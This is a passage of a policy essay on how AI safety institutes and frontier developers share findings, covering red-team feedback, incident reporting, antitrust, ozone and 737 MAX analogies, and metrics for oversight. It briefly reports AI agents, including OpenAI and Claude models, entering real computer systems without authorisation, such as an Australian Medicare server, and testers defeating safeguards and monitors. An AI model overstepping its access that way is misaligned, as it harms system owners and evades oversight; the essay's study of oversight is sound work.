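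The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) do little more than confirm the collaboration and refer readers to the companies' posts for the results. The nearest thing to an independent judgement is UK AISI's view, relayed by OpenAI, that the full set of safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past them, and set off so many alarms while developing an attack that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

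Some of the weaknesses might never have mattered in practice. The testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and knew how the safeguards worked, and the company had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers have none of these advantages. OpenAI's other testing campaigns took more than 5,000 hours, so the company might have found some of the same flaws without UK AISI.

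An agency can get better evidence by agreeing at the start to test each repair. It could then publish the dates of its report and the repair, along with the result of the second test. That test should include variations on the original attack, since a developer can block one version while others still work. Both companies say that continuing work is more productive than a single evaluation, which is a reason to keep testing after any fixed review period ends. The developers' 2026 test documents still list weaknesses that UK AISI found, so feedback has continued.

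### Passing lessons to other developers

Fixing a weakness at one company does not fix it at its competitors. In July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Each company could have used the other's experience to decide what to look for in its own records.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to share such lessons without giving away a company's secrets. Developers would send the most sensitive details only to government. Other developers and independent experts would receive what they need to recognise a danger and protect against it.

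| Information | Recipients | Example from cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Government only | The hardware and data centres used for training |
| Risks and harms | Government, participating developers, independent experts | Incidents in which someone used a system to enter a network without permission |
| Mitigations | Government, participating developers, independent experts | Security standards and access controls |

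An incident report would describe what the system did but omit its architecture, training methods and data. The version sent to other developers could also omit the company's name, though the industry is so small that readers might guess it. A developer would receive reports only if it contributed its own. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, also suggest that developers pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith.

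The reciprocity rule discourages companies from taking information without giving any. But a company that stays out misses the warnings, and its users may face the same danger. An agency could keep the rule for routine reports and send urgent warnings to everyone.

The boundary between the categories is harder to draw, because a technique for making a model behave well can also make it more capable. In the scheme's biology examples, only government would see the list of biological data used in training. Other developers would learn which dangerous papers the company had excluded, and they could infer a good deal about the rest of the data from a detailed account of the exclusions.

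Six developers have begun sharing information under an agreement of their own. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company may use what it receives only for listed safety and security purposes, such as designing tests or improving safeguards. The pilot covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

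The Frontier Model Forum says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but doesn't identify any of them. This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's account of a specific flaw that it repaired in a day. All three categories cover problems, although members may use what they learn to build remedies. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report remedies too.

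The Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments in May 2026. An agency that wants a warning to reach every leading developer must therefore itself contact companies outside the Forum, such as xAI. The Forum also advises governments against sharing schemes in which taking part triggers a duty to report, since companies would then share less. This advice is reasonable for near misses and early suspicions. But a company should have the same duty to report a serious incident whether or not it has told the Forum, because otherwise companies could use membership to avoid the law.

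### Competition law

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without weighing their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks courts would probably uphold most safety cooperation between labs, such as sharing incident reports or testing each other's models. An agreement to pause development is legally much riskier because it resembles a restriction on output.

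Uncertainty about antitrust law can still stop engineers from sharing something lawful. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say off the record that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason for the lack of collaboration on security. In December 2024 the two federal antitrust authorities added to the uncertainty by withdrawing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

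The lawyers are cautious partly because a company that loses a private antitrust suit normally pays three times the harm it caused. Suppose sharing a testing method would save a developer $1 million, but its lawyers see a 1% chance of losing a case over $50 million of harm. The expected loss is $1.5 million (1% of $150 million), so the developer keeps the method to itself. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the authorities of a joint research project can limit damages to the actual harm. That would reduce the expected loss to $500,000 and make sharing worthwhile. Felstead thinks the Act would cover much joint safety testing but perhaps not a coordinated pause.

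Developers disagree about whether they need more protection from antitrust law. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety conversations. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for one, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, as The Indian Express reported in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He fears that established companies would use the two together to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, the acting head of antitrust at the Justice Department, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, according to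 Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

The courts may settle part of the question. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow AI progress.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, would exempt two kinds of cooperation. Companies could exchange information about defined risks, including weapons development and loss of human control over AI. They could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first notified the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the proposed restriction. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct served another purpose. The second requirement could be hard to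 meet for a technique that makes a model both safer and more useful.

The bill's protection for information sharing doesn't cover prices or costs, so developers would still be wary of telling each other what a safeguard costs. A public agency can collect the figures from each company separately and publish a range. It can also pass on technical warnings, so competitors don't have to agree on anything. If a delay is necessary, a government requirement is the safest legal basis for it. Felstead notes that developers would not break antitrust law by pausing to comply with one.

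### What a binding target did for ozone protection

Companies may share more about remedies once a law makes those remedies necessary. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It also required governments to have expert panels review the evidence for the controls at least every four years.

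The technology panel, now called the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, had committees for the main uses of the chemicals, including refrigeration, foams, solvents and firefighting. Many members worked for companies that made or used the chemicals. The committees asked where companies could replace them, with what, and how soon.

A manufacturer that cleaned circuit boards with CFCs needed those answers as much as any government did, because its supply was about to shrink. If one member said a replacement was impossible, engineers from other companies could explain how they had managed it. An agency that questions one firm at a time doesn't have this check. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely in industrial countries by 2000, and two years later they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

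The ratchet effect might have kept the engineers quiet, since their findings could lead to stricter targets. But companies with substitutes to sell gained from an earlier deadline. Users without a substitute had a reason to explain their difficulties in detail, because they could seek an exemption for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers.

AI has only separate parts of this arrangement. The International AI Safety Report brings together published research, the Frontier Model Forum circulates companies' private findings, and the EU's AI Act obliges providers to manage systemic risks. The Act doesn't give engineers from competing companies a common numerical target. There is no agreed unit that would make a model's risk as easy to measure as tonnes of CFCs were.

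A regulator could start with a narrower, measurable target. For example, it could require a model's safeguards against biological misuse to hold for at least 40 hours before skilled testers with a set level of access find a general way around them. UK AISI already records how long such searches take. A panel of engineers from developers, testing agencies and universities could then report each year on how companies met the target and whether to raise it.

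### Choosing the form of a requirement

A regulator can turn what it has learned into three main kinds of requirement. It can prescribe a specific safeguard that developers must use. It can set a performance standard, which specifies a result and leaves the method to developers. Or it can require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer then has to convince the regulator that the argument is sound.

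| Form | What the agency must know | How it can freeze knowledge | How it can misuse knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed safeguard: "install this filter" | Which method works on every system the rule covers | Developers keep the filter after a better one appears | One company's method becomes a duty for competitors it may not suit |
| Performance standard: "block 95% of disguised requests" | How to measure the result and what level is adequate | The test falls behind new attacks | The company that revealed 95% was possible faces a stricter rule |
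| Safety case: "show that the system is safe enough" | Enough to find the flaws in an expert argument | An approved case becomes a template that others copy | Reviewers rely on evidence that the developer selected |

Prescribing a safeguard requires the most knowledge before the rule takes effect, but makes compliance easy to check. It suits simple measures that are unlikely to change, such as keeping a complete log of what an AI agent does. If a rule describes a filter in detail, attackers could use it to learn exactly what they have to defeat.

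For a performance standard, the agency can know less about how safeguards work but needs a good test. Suppose the standard requires a filter to block 95% of disguised requests, and a developer's filter blocks only 90%. The filter has about a 39% chance of passing a 20-request test by luck, but less than a 1% chance of passing a 200-request test. The agency also has to change the requests regularly, or developers will learn to block the test requests and little else.

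A safety case leaves more of the work to the developer. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain that the method spread in industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that design rules did not make companies examine the safety of the whole system. Buhl and colleagues think the method suits AI because good rules are hard to specify, developers know more than regulators, and the few companies affected can afford the work.

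Safety cases also have serious weaknesses. Reviewing one takes judgement, so a regulator can accept an inadequate case, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether the regulator was too lenient. A regulator that never has to specify good practice may also develop less expertise of its own. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, although the people who use them mostly think they do.

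In an example from their paper, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of at least one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Even with no such events, it would take about 30 million years of operation to be 95% confident that a system is below this level. Experience alone could therefore never show that the system is safe enough, so much depends on the argument.

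The developer in the example argues instead that its model isn't capable enough to cause such harm. Its argument allows for a year of improvements in how people use the model and for some further training. Beyond that, the developer would need a new case. This argument is much harder to make for hacking now that models have completed UK AISI's most difficult simulation. A developer would have to show that its safeguards hold, which requires evidence about many possible attacks.

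A regulator can combine the forms by setting a performance standard and naming one safeguard it will accept as sufficient, while letting a developer use another method if a safety case supports it. The named safeguard should have an expiry date. A small company would have a clear way to comply, and a large one could still try something better.

The evidence that requirements change systems is better for CFCs than for AI, because the EU's powers to enforce AI requirements are new. Agency testing has started to influence voluntary standards. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents OpenAI's work with CAISI and UK AISI as a foundation for common testing practices. It recommends that test reports disclose which system the testers examined, what tools and resources they had, and how they checked the results. Standards like these would make results easier to compare, but a developer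 could follow them and still release a dangerous model.

### Sharing with other governments

Most governments have no leading developer in their country, so they depend on others for early knowledge. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes three tiers for what the British and American institutes should share with an international network of similar bodies. It sorts useful information by whether it might contain company secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or threaten national security.

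| Tier | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute | Share with the whole network |
| "Gray Area" | Early research, detailed testing methods, test results after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Unreleased models and their test results, company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at developers | Withhold from the network, perhaps share with a close ally |

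Sharing the first tier has few drawbacks and saves other institutes from repeating work. A common definition of an incident, for example, would let them compare reports from different countries. Results obtained after a release are harder to classify, because a detailed account can embarrass a developer that cooperated voluntarily and make it less willing to do so again.

The tiers depend on relations between governments, which can change quickly. In 2025 CAISI and UK AISI were close enough to test the same companies' systems together, and their work led to the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic described. A year later the White House asked developers to delay UK AISI's access to new models. The best evidence that sharing between governments improved a system therefore comes from two trusted allies who shared the most sensitive kind of material. It is weak evidence of what a larger network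 that exchanges definitions and software would achieve.

The proposal has no tier for telling a government that an AI agent has broken into one of its own systems. In the Medicare case, Australia needed to know when the intrusion happened, how the agent got in and whom to contact at OpenAI. An institute that learns of such a breach should give the affected government these facts directly and immediately, even if it withholds the details from the rest of the network.

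Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could lead every institute to use the same methods. If three independent tests each have a 20% chance of missing a danger, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. Three institutes that use the same test could all miss it together. Sharing software but writing some of the tasks separately would preserve some of the protection that independent tests provide.

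### One safeguard through all four uses

Anthropic built a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories, which know which information is dangerous. In preliminary tests, it distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with 96% accuracy. Anthropic now uses it on conversations with Claude and said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

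A competitor considering adopting the classifier would need to know how Anthropic handles false alarms, as well as how accurate the classifier is. If one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier mislabels 4% of both dangerous and harmless conversations, it would raise about 400 false alarms for every dangerous conversation it catches.

In a hypothetical case, an agency helps a developer build a monitor to stop AI agents from entering computer systems outside their task. Five developers are in the agency's country and a sixth is abroad. Each developer's agents try to enter such systems 100 times a year. Existing monitors stop 60 of those attempts, and the new one stops 90.

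| Use of the knowledge | Who adopts the monitor | Attempts that succeed each year |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Nobody | 240 |
| Feedback | The developer that worked with the agency | 210 |
| Spreading | Three more developers in the same country | 120 |
| Requirement | The last developer in that country | 90 |
| Other governments | The developer abroad | 60 |

The agency's feedback could fail to improve other systems if the developer installs the monitor only on those the agency examined. METR found a similar gap in Anthropic's monitoring. If the agency has lost its access by then, it has to rely on the company's account of the improvement.

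A competitor might not adopt the monitor because its lawyers forbid a technical meeting, or because its engineers cannot fit the design to their own software. A written description may not be enough for those engineers. The agency could arrange for someone who built the original monitor to spend a week with each of the other teams, under terms that limit the discussion to the monitor.

The requirement could take years to pass, and the last developer has little reason to act before it does. Legislators might also copy the original design into the law. If agents later learn to work in ways that the design cannot detect, all five developers would have to keep running it while the number of successful attempts rose. If the law instead required them to stop 90 of every 100 attempts, they could replace the design, provided the agency kept its test up to date.

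A foreign government may lack the staff to run the test or the legal power to make its developer take part. The agency's own government may also not let it share the method. If the agency published the test without the monitor's design, the foreign developer could at least measure its own performance, and its customers could ask for the result.

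## Judging whether the exchange works

The amount of contact between an agency and a developer doesn't show whether their exchange works, because they can meet every week, share hundreds of documents and still leave a dangerous flaw in place. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worked with Boeing for years on the 737 MAX airliner before certifying it in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed less than five months apart, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

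### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down in certain conditions. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines made the plane less stable. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

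The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf. In late 2013 it had delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By March 2017 there were 91 plans, and it had delegated all of them, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, which covers an investigation by the Transportation Department's watchdog. The FAA had originally reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it delegated that approval as well, Insurance Journal (2020) reports. The FAA's Boeing office had 42 employees to oversee 1,500 Boeing representatives, or about 36 each, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

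The crucial change came in March 2016, when Boeing managers approved a redesign that made MCAS much more powerful, letting the software push the nose down harder and at lower speeds. FAA pilots who flew the plane in tests knew about the change, but the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not know about it when he recommended leaving MCAS to Boeing. Hours after approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed thought the software still worked as originally designed.

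Formal access did not help because nobody at the FAA was responsible for combining the information. A joint review by aviation authorities found that information about MCAS had reached "disconnected groups" in fragments. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's Democratic staff quote the review in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

Other information stayed within Boeing. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result.

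Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. One of its lawyers told the committee that employees had repeatedly named the system to the FAA and described it as new. That may be true, but the FAA's engineers could not learn from this how powerful MCAS had become. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* later concluded that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established certification process. A reviewer who checked only whether everyone followed the procedure would therefore have missed the problem.

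The FAA's certification engineers examined MCAS in detail only after the first crash. An FAA risk analysis projected more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years if nobody changed the software, as Good Morning America reported. Boeing was aiming to finish a redesign by 12 April 2019, but the second plane crashed on 10 March.

### Four failures and their signs

Selective disclosure means a firm shares accurate facts but leaves out those that would change the agency's decision. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an older system, and an employee who represented the FAA approved the plan. A reviewer can look for this by comparing how a firm describes a system to its own engineers and to officials. Another sign is that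 officials keep hearing bad news from sources other than the firm. For example, seven whistleblowers from the FAA and the industry contacted the Senate Commerce Committee about aviation safety.

Information overload occurs when an agency receives more than it can read. The House committee collected about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. At two minutes a page, one person would need 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. Learner's *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2011) notes that companies' lawyers have a legitimate reason to submit so much, because courts may refuse to hear an argument that a company did not first make to the agency. An important fact can still go unread. An agency is probably overloaded if its staff cannot name the three most important risks in a submission, or if its questions concern only the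 summary. It can ask the developer to rank the risks and identify the evidence for each, then read a random sample of the rest to see what the ranking left out.

Regulatory capture is a condition in which an agency serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. Von Knebel distinguishes three forms.

| Form | How it works | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Officials or their agency depend on the industry for money or jobs | Decisions become more lenient as a budget negotiation or job move approaches |
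| Cultural | Officials identify with a firm's staff, defer to their status or feel loyal to them | Managers overrule technical staff without a written technical reason |
| Informational | Officials have no source of evidence except the firm | All the figures behind a decision come from the firm |

Drug companies pay fees that fund much of the US Food and Drug Administration's review work. Von Knebel notes that approvals have become faster and that more drugs have had to be withdrawn after approval. This fits material capture, though faster reviews could also lead to more mistakes without any bias towards the companies. Industry can also dominate the groups that advise an agency. The EU's expert group on AI ethics had only four ethicists among its 52 members and dropped its proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens.

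Cultural capture is harder to document, but staff often notice it. The House committee reports that FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists over lightning protection on another plane, the 787. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason for staying silent. Boeing's own survey in 2016, two years before the first crash, found that 39% of responding employees who represented the FAA felt "undue pressure". An anonymous survey like this is an inexpensive way to look for capture.

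An agency becomes more dependent on a developer when it keeps borrowing knowledge and never builds its own. It may not notice, because asking the developer is quicker each time than training someone. Von Knebel warns that trial programmes and other temporary arrangements can make the problem worse if the agency treats them as a substitute for its own expertise. One sign of dependence is that officials cannot repeat a test without the developer's engineers. Another is that each year they ask fewer difficult questions and delegate a larger share of their work. An AI agency should also check whether it is using a developer's model to analyse that developer's records.

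### Where the comparison with AI fails

The FAA could refuse to certify a plane and could ground one that was already flying. UK AISI and the US testing centre have no such power over AI models. If either had learned of a change to a model comparable to the MCAS redesign, it might have been unable to stop the release.

Boeing had the decisive measurements, so if it had been completely honest, the FAA would have received a test result and a description of what the software could do. An AI developer may not know how its model will behave in unfamiliar conditions, so its honesty would help an agency less. AI models also change more often than planes. The FAA missed one major change in the year before certification, while an AI agency may have to track small changes made every day.

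In AI, a long period without known accidents is much weaker evidence that the exchange works than it is in aviation. A plane crash is impossible to overlook, and investigators can search the wreckage for the cause, but an AI agent can break into a server without anyone noticing for weeks, as one did in Australia.

The MAX is also unusual even within aviation, because investigators studied it after it had failed. The department's auditors say the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record. The case shows how delegation can go wrong, but not how often it does.

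### Measuring delay in the Medicare case

The most useful single measure is probably how long after a firm discovers a problem the agency learns of it, because this shows how the exchange handles bad news. Measuring it requires at least three dates: when the event happened, when the firm found out and when the right officials heard.

In the Medicare case, the breach happened on 18 June 2026 (US time), and OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. A reviewer who knew only that OpenAI discovered the breach in August would estimate the company's delay at 10 to 40 days. But OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, so the delay was at least 29 days.

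| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's discovery | 44 to 55 |
| OpenAI's discovery to its email | 29 to 40 |
| Breach to email | 84 |
| OpenAI's discovery to the Australian AI Safety Institute hearing of it | 38 to 49 |

More than half of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. A strict reporting deadline would not have shortened that delay, but better monitoring might have. The last row matters because the email reached an agency that could repair the server, while the institute that studies AI safety heard nine days later. The FAA had a similar problem when its test pilots knew about the MCAS redesign but its safety engineer did not.

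Boeing took much longer to disclose another problem. It discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the plane's two angle sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the House investigation, wrote that the company concealed this from the FAA for more than a year.

A firm can make its reporting delays look shorter by counting an incident as discovered only when a committee confirms it, or by leaving its logs unread. The agency should therefore measure delay from the first internal record and also report the time since the event. Even then, a firm that searches its old logs will look worse than one that never does, because it will report older incidents. The agency can correct for this by recording how much of their logs the firms searched.

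Averages can also mislead. If a firm reports nine trivial incidents after one day each and a serious one after 84 days, its median delay is one day. The agency should publish the longest delay and give separate figures for serious incidents.

### Four other measures

Each of these measures can help a reviewer, but a firm or an agency can improve the figure without improving safety.

| Measure | How to game it | Protection |
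|---|---|---|
| Share of a firm's claims that the agency checks independently | Make or check many easy claims | Choose claims by how much harm an error could do |
| Share of findings repaired | Record many minor findings, or block only the reported attack | List serious findings separately and test variations |
| Unfavourable facts volunteered | Offer trivial facts, or ones about to become public | Count only facts that changed a decision |
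| Knowledge retained after staff leave | Write long handover files that nobody uses | Have a new employee repeat an old test |

The FAA's figures on delegation could have warned a reviewer that independent checking might be weakening. The agency kept 68% of the MAX certification plans in late 2013, 13% three years later and none by March 2017. An agency can reasonably hand over routine work once it has settled the hard questions, so the fall doesn't prove failure. But it should have led someone to ask whether MCAS was routine.

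An agency can also run a test itself and still not be independent. Before letting the 737 MAX fly again, the FAA used a simulator to test pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. Boeing "inappropriately influenced" those tests, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. A test should count as independent only if the agency chose the conditions and the firm's staff could not coach the participants.

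A high completion rate can hide an important unfinished repair, as the aftermath of the MAX shows. The department's auditors made 14 recommendations to the FAA in 2021, and 12 of them (86%) were complete by June 2026. One of the two still open was to update the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft designs, as Boeing did when it put MCAS on the MAX.

The number of facts a developer volunteers is hard to interpret because the agency doesn't know how many it withheld. The agency can make a rough estimate by comparing two sources. Suppose a developer reports 12 incidents in a year, while employees and outside researchers report ten, including four that the developer also reported. The developer therefore disclosed 40% of the incidents that the others reported. If it disclosed the same share of all incidents, there were about 30 (12 ÷ 0.4). The two sources together reported 18, so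 about 12 remain unknown to the agency. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. If both sources tend to notice the same obvious incidents, the estimate will be too low, and the agency should treat it as a minimum.

To measure how much knowledge it has retained, the agency can randomly choose old tests whose designers left a year ago. For each test, someone who never worked with the designer tries to run it from the agency's records and explain the result. The agency should record whether the tester had to call the designer or ask the developer for help. If testers can run and explain only one test in five without such help, most of the knowledge left with the designers.

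### Would the developer have found the weakness anyway?

When an agency finds a serious weakness and the developer repairs it, that may not show that the agency made a difference, because the developer's own testers might have found it a week later. The agency contributes by finding weaknesses that nobody else would have found before an attacker did, or that others would have found only much later.

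A fairly cheap way to estimate this is to seal the agency's findings for a short time:

1. The agency tests an unreleased model and deposits its findings with a neutral third party.
2. The developer's testers continue their own search for two weeks without seeing the findings.
3. The third party compares the two lists and gives the developer everything.

If the agency found 12 weaknesses and the developer independently found five of them, the agency contributed up to seven, though the developer might have found some of those later. The developer could also make itself look better by assigning extra testers for the two weeks, so the agency should compare the testers' hours with the usual number. Sealing the agency's findings is acceptable only if nobody is using the model yet and the developer will have time for repairs. The two weeks would take up almost half of a review limited to 30 days.

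Comparing tested models with untested ones avoids this delay, but the two groups may differ for other reasons. Agencies usually choose the most capable models, which attract more attacks. Developers that volunteer for testing may also be more careful than those that refuse. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, so that model could be compared with Anthropic's earlier models, which the institute had tested. But the newer model may have different abilities, and Anthropic could still apply what it had learned from the institute.

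Random selection deals with most of these differences. An agency that cannot test everything at once can draw lots to decide what to test first and test the rest later. Suppose developers submit 20 safeguards and the agency tests ten, chosen at random, in the first three months. Before the agency starts on the other ten, an outside team attacks all 20 without knowing which have been tested. The team gets past three of the ten tested safeguards and seven of the ten untested ones.

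Even if the agency's work had made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 9% of the time. With 40 safeguards and the same success rates, the figure falls to about 1%. Agencies could assess that many safeguards by combining results from several years or countries, provided they used the same outside test.

A developer that learns from the agency's first findings may also improve the safeguards still waiting for a test. This is good for safety, but it narrows the gap between tested and untested safeguards, which makes the agency look less useful than it was. Staggering access by developer would prevent some of this, but there are too few developers for the comparison to give strong evidence. If an agency draws lots to choose two of five developers to test first, there are only ten possible pairs. Even if testing had no effect, the draw would have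 a one-in-ten chance of picking the two developers with the safest models.

Unless a law required these studies, developers would have to agree to them. The safeguards study is the easiest for them to accept because it compares parts of a product instead of ranking companies. An agency should not delay telling a developer about a weakness in a released model just to get a cleaner result.

### How much closeness is worth the risk?

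Coglianese and colleagues defend close contact between governments and firms because governments can rarely gather information about a firm's operations cheaply on their own. They acknowledge that favouring a cooperative firm might count as regulatory capture, but think the public can still benefit.

Learner, an environmental lawyer, also opposes keeping officials apart from the people they regulate. He was responding to the law professor Wendy Wagner, who had suggested that a small team inside an agency draft its first proposals in complete isolation from interested parties. Learner argues that such a team would not be neutral and would be secretive and largely unaccountable. He would instead train officials to manage large proceedings, and he says firms with opposing interests can correct one another. For example, makers of pollution control equipment have joined environmental groups in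 arguing for stricter limits on coal plants. Companies that sell monitoring tools for AI agents might similarly argue for stricter limits on AI, although they would also have a commercial interest in the outcome.

The House committee was much more critical of close ties, concluding that the FAA's arrangements with Boeing created inherent conflicts of interest and endangered passengers. The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, had earlier said that the system was not broken but could improve, according to Good Morning America. Von Knebel adds that strong capture can leave the public worse off than no regulation. Passengers and airlines relied on the FAA's approval of the MAX, and people may similarly rely on an AI model that a government has tested. A captured agency can therefore do harm by making a dangerous product look safe.

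The disagreement depends partly on how much an agency learns from close contact with developers and how much firmness it loses. Suppose an agency that keeps its distance from developers hears about 40% of serious problems and acts properly on 90% of those, so it deals with 36% of all serious problems. If close contact lets it hear about 70%, it does better only if it still acts properly on more than about half of them. Nobody has measured these shares for AI, but an agency that follows up its own findings could start measuring them.

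The MAX case is a better argument for giving someone at the agency all the relevant information, and having that person analyse the most dangerous component without relying on the manufacturer, than for keeping engineers apart. The FAA staff who knew about the redesign were the ones who flew the plane. An agency can also use part of Wagner's idea without the secrecy. Before each major meeting with a developer, its testers could write down their provisional conclusion and what evidence would change it. A reviewer could later check how often they moved towards the developer's position and whether they had seen any new evidence when they did.
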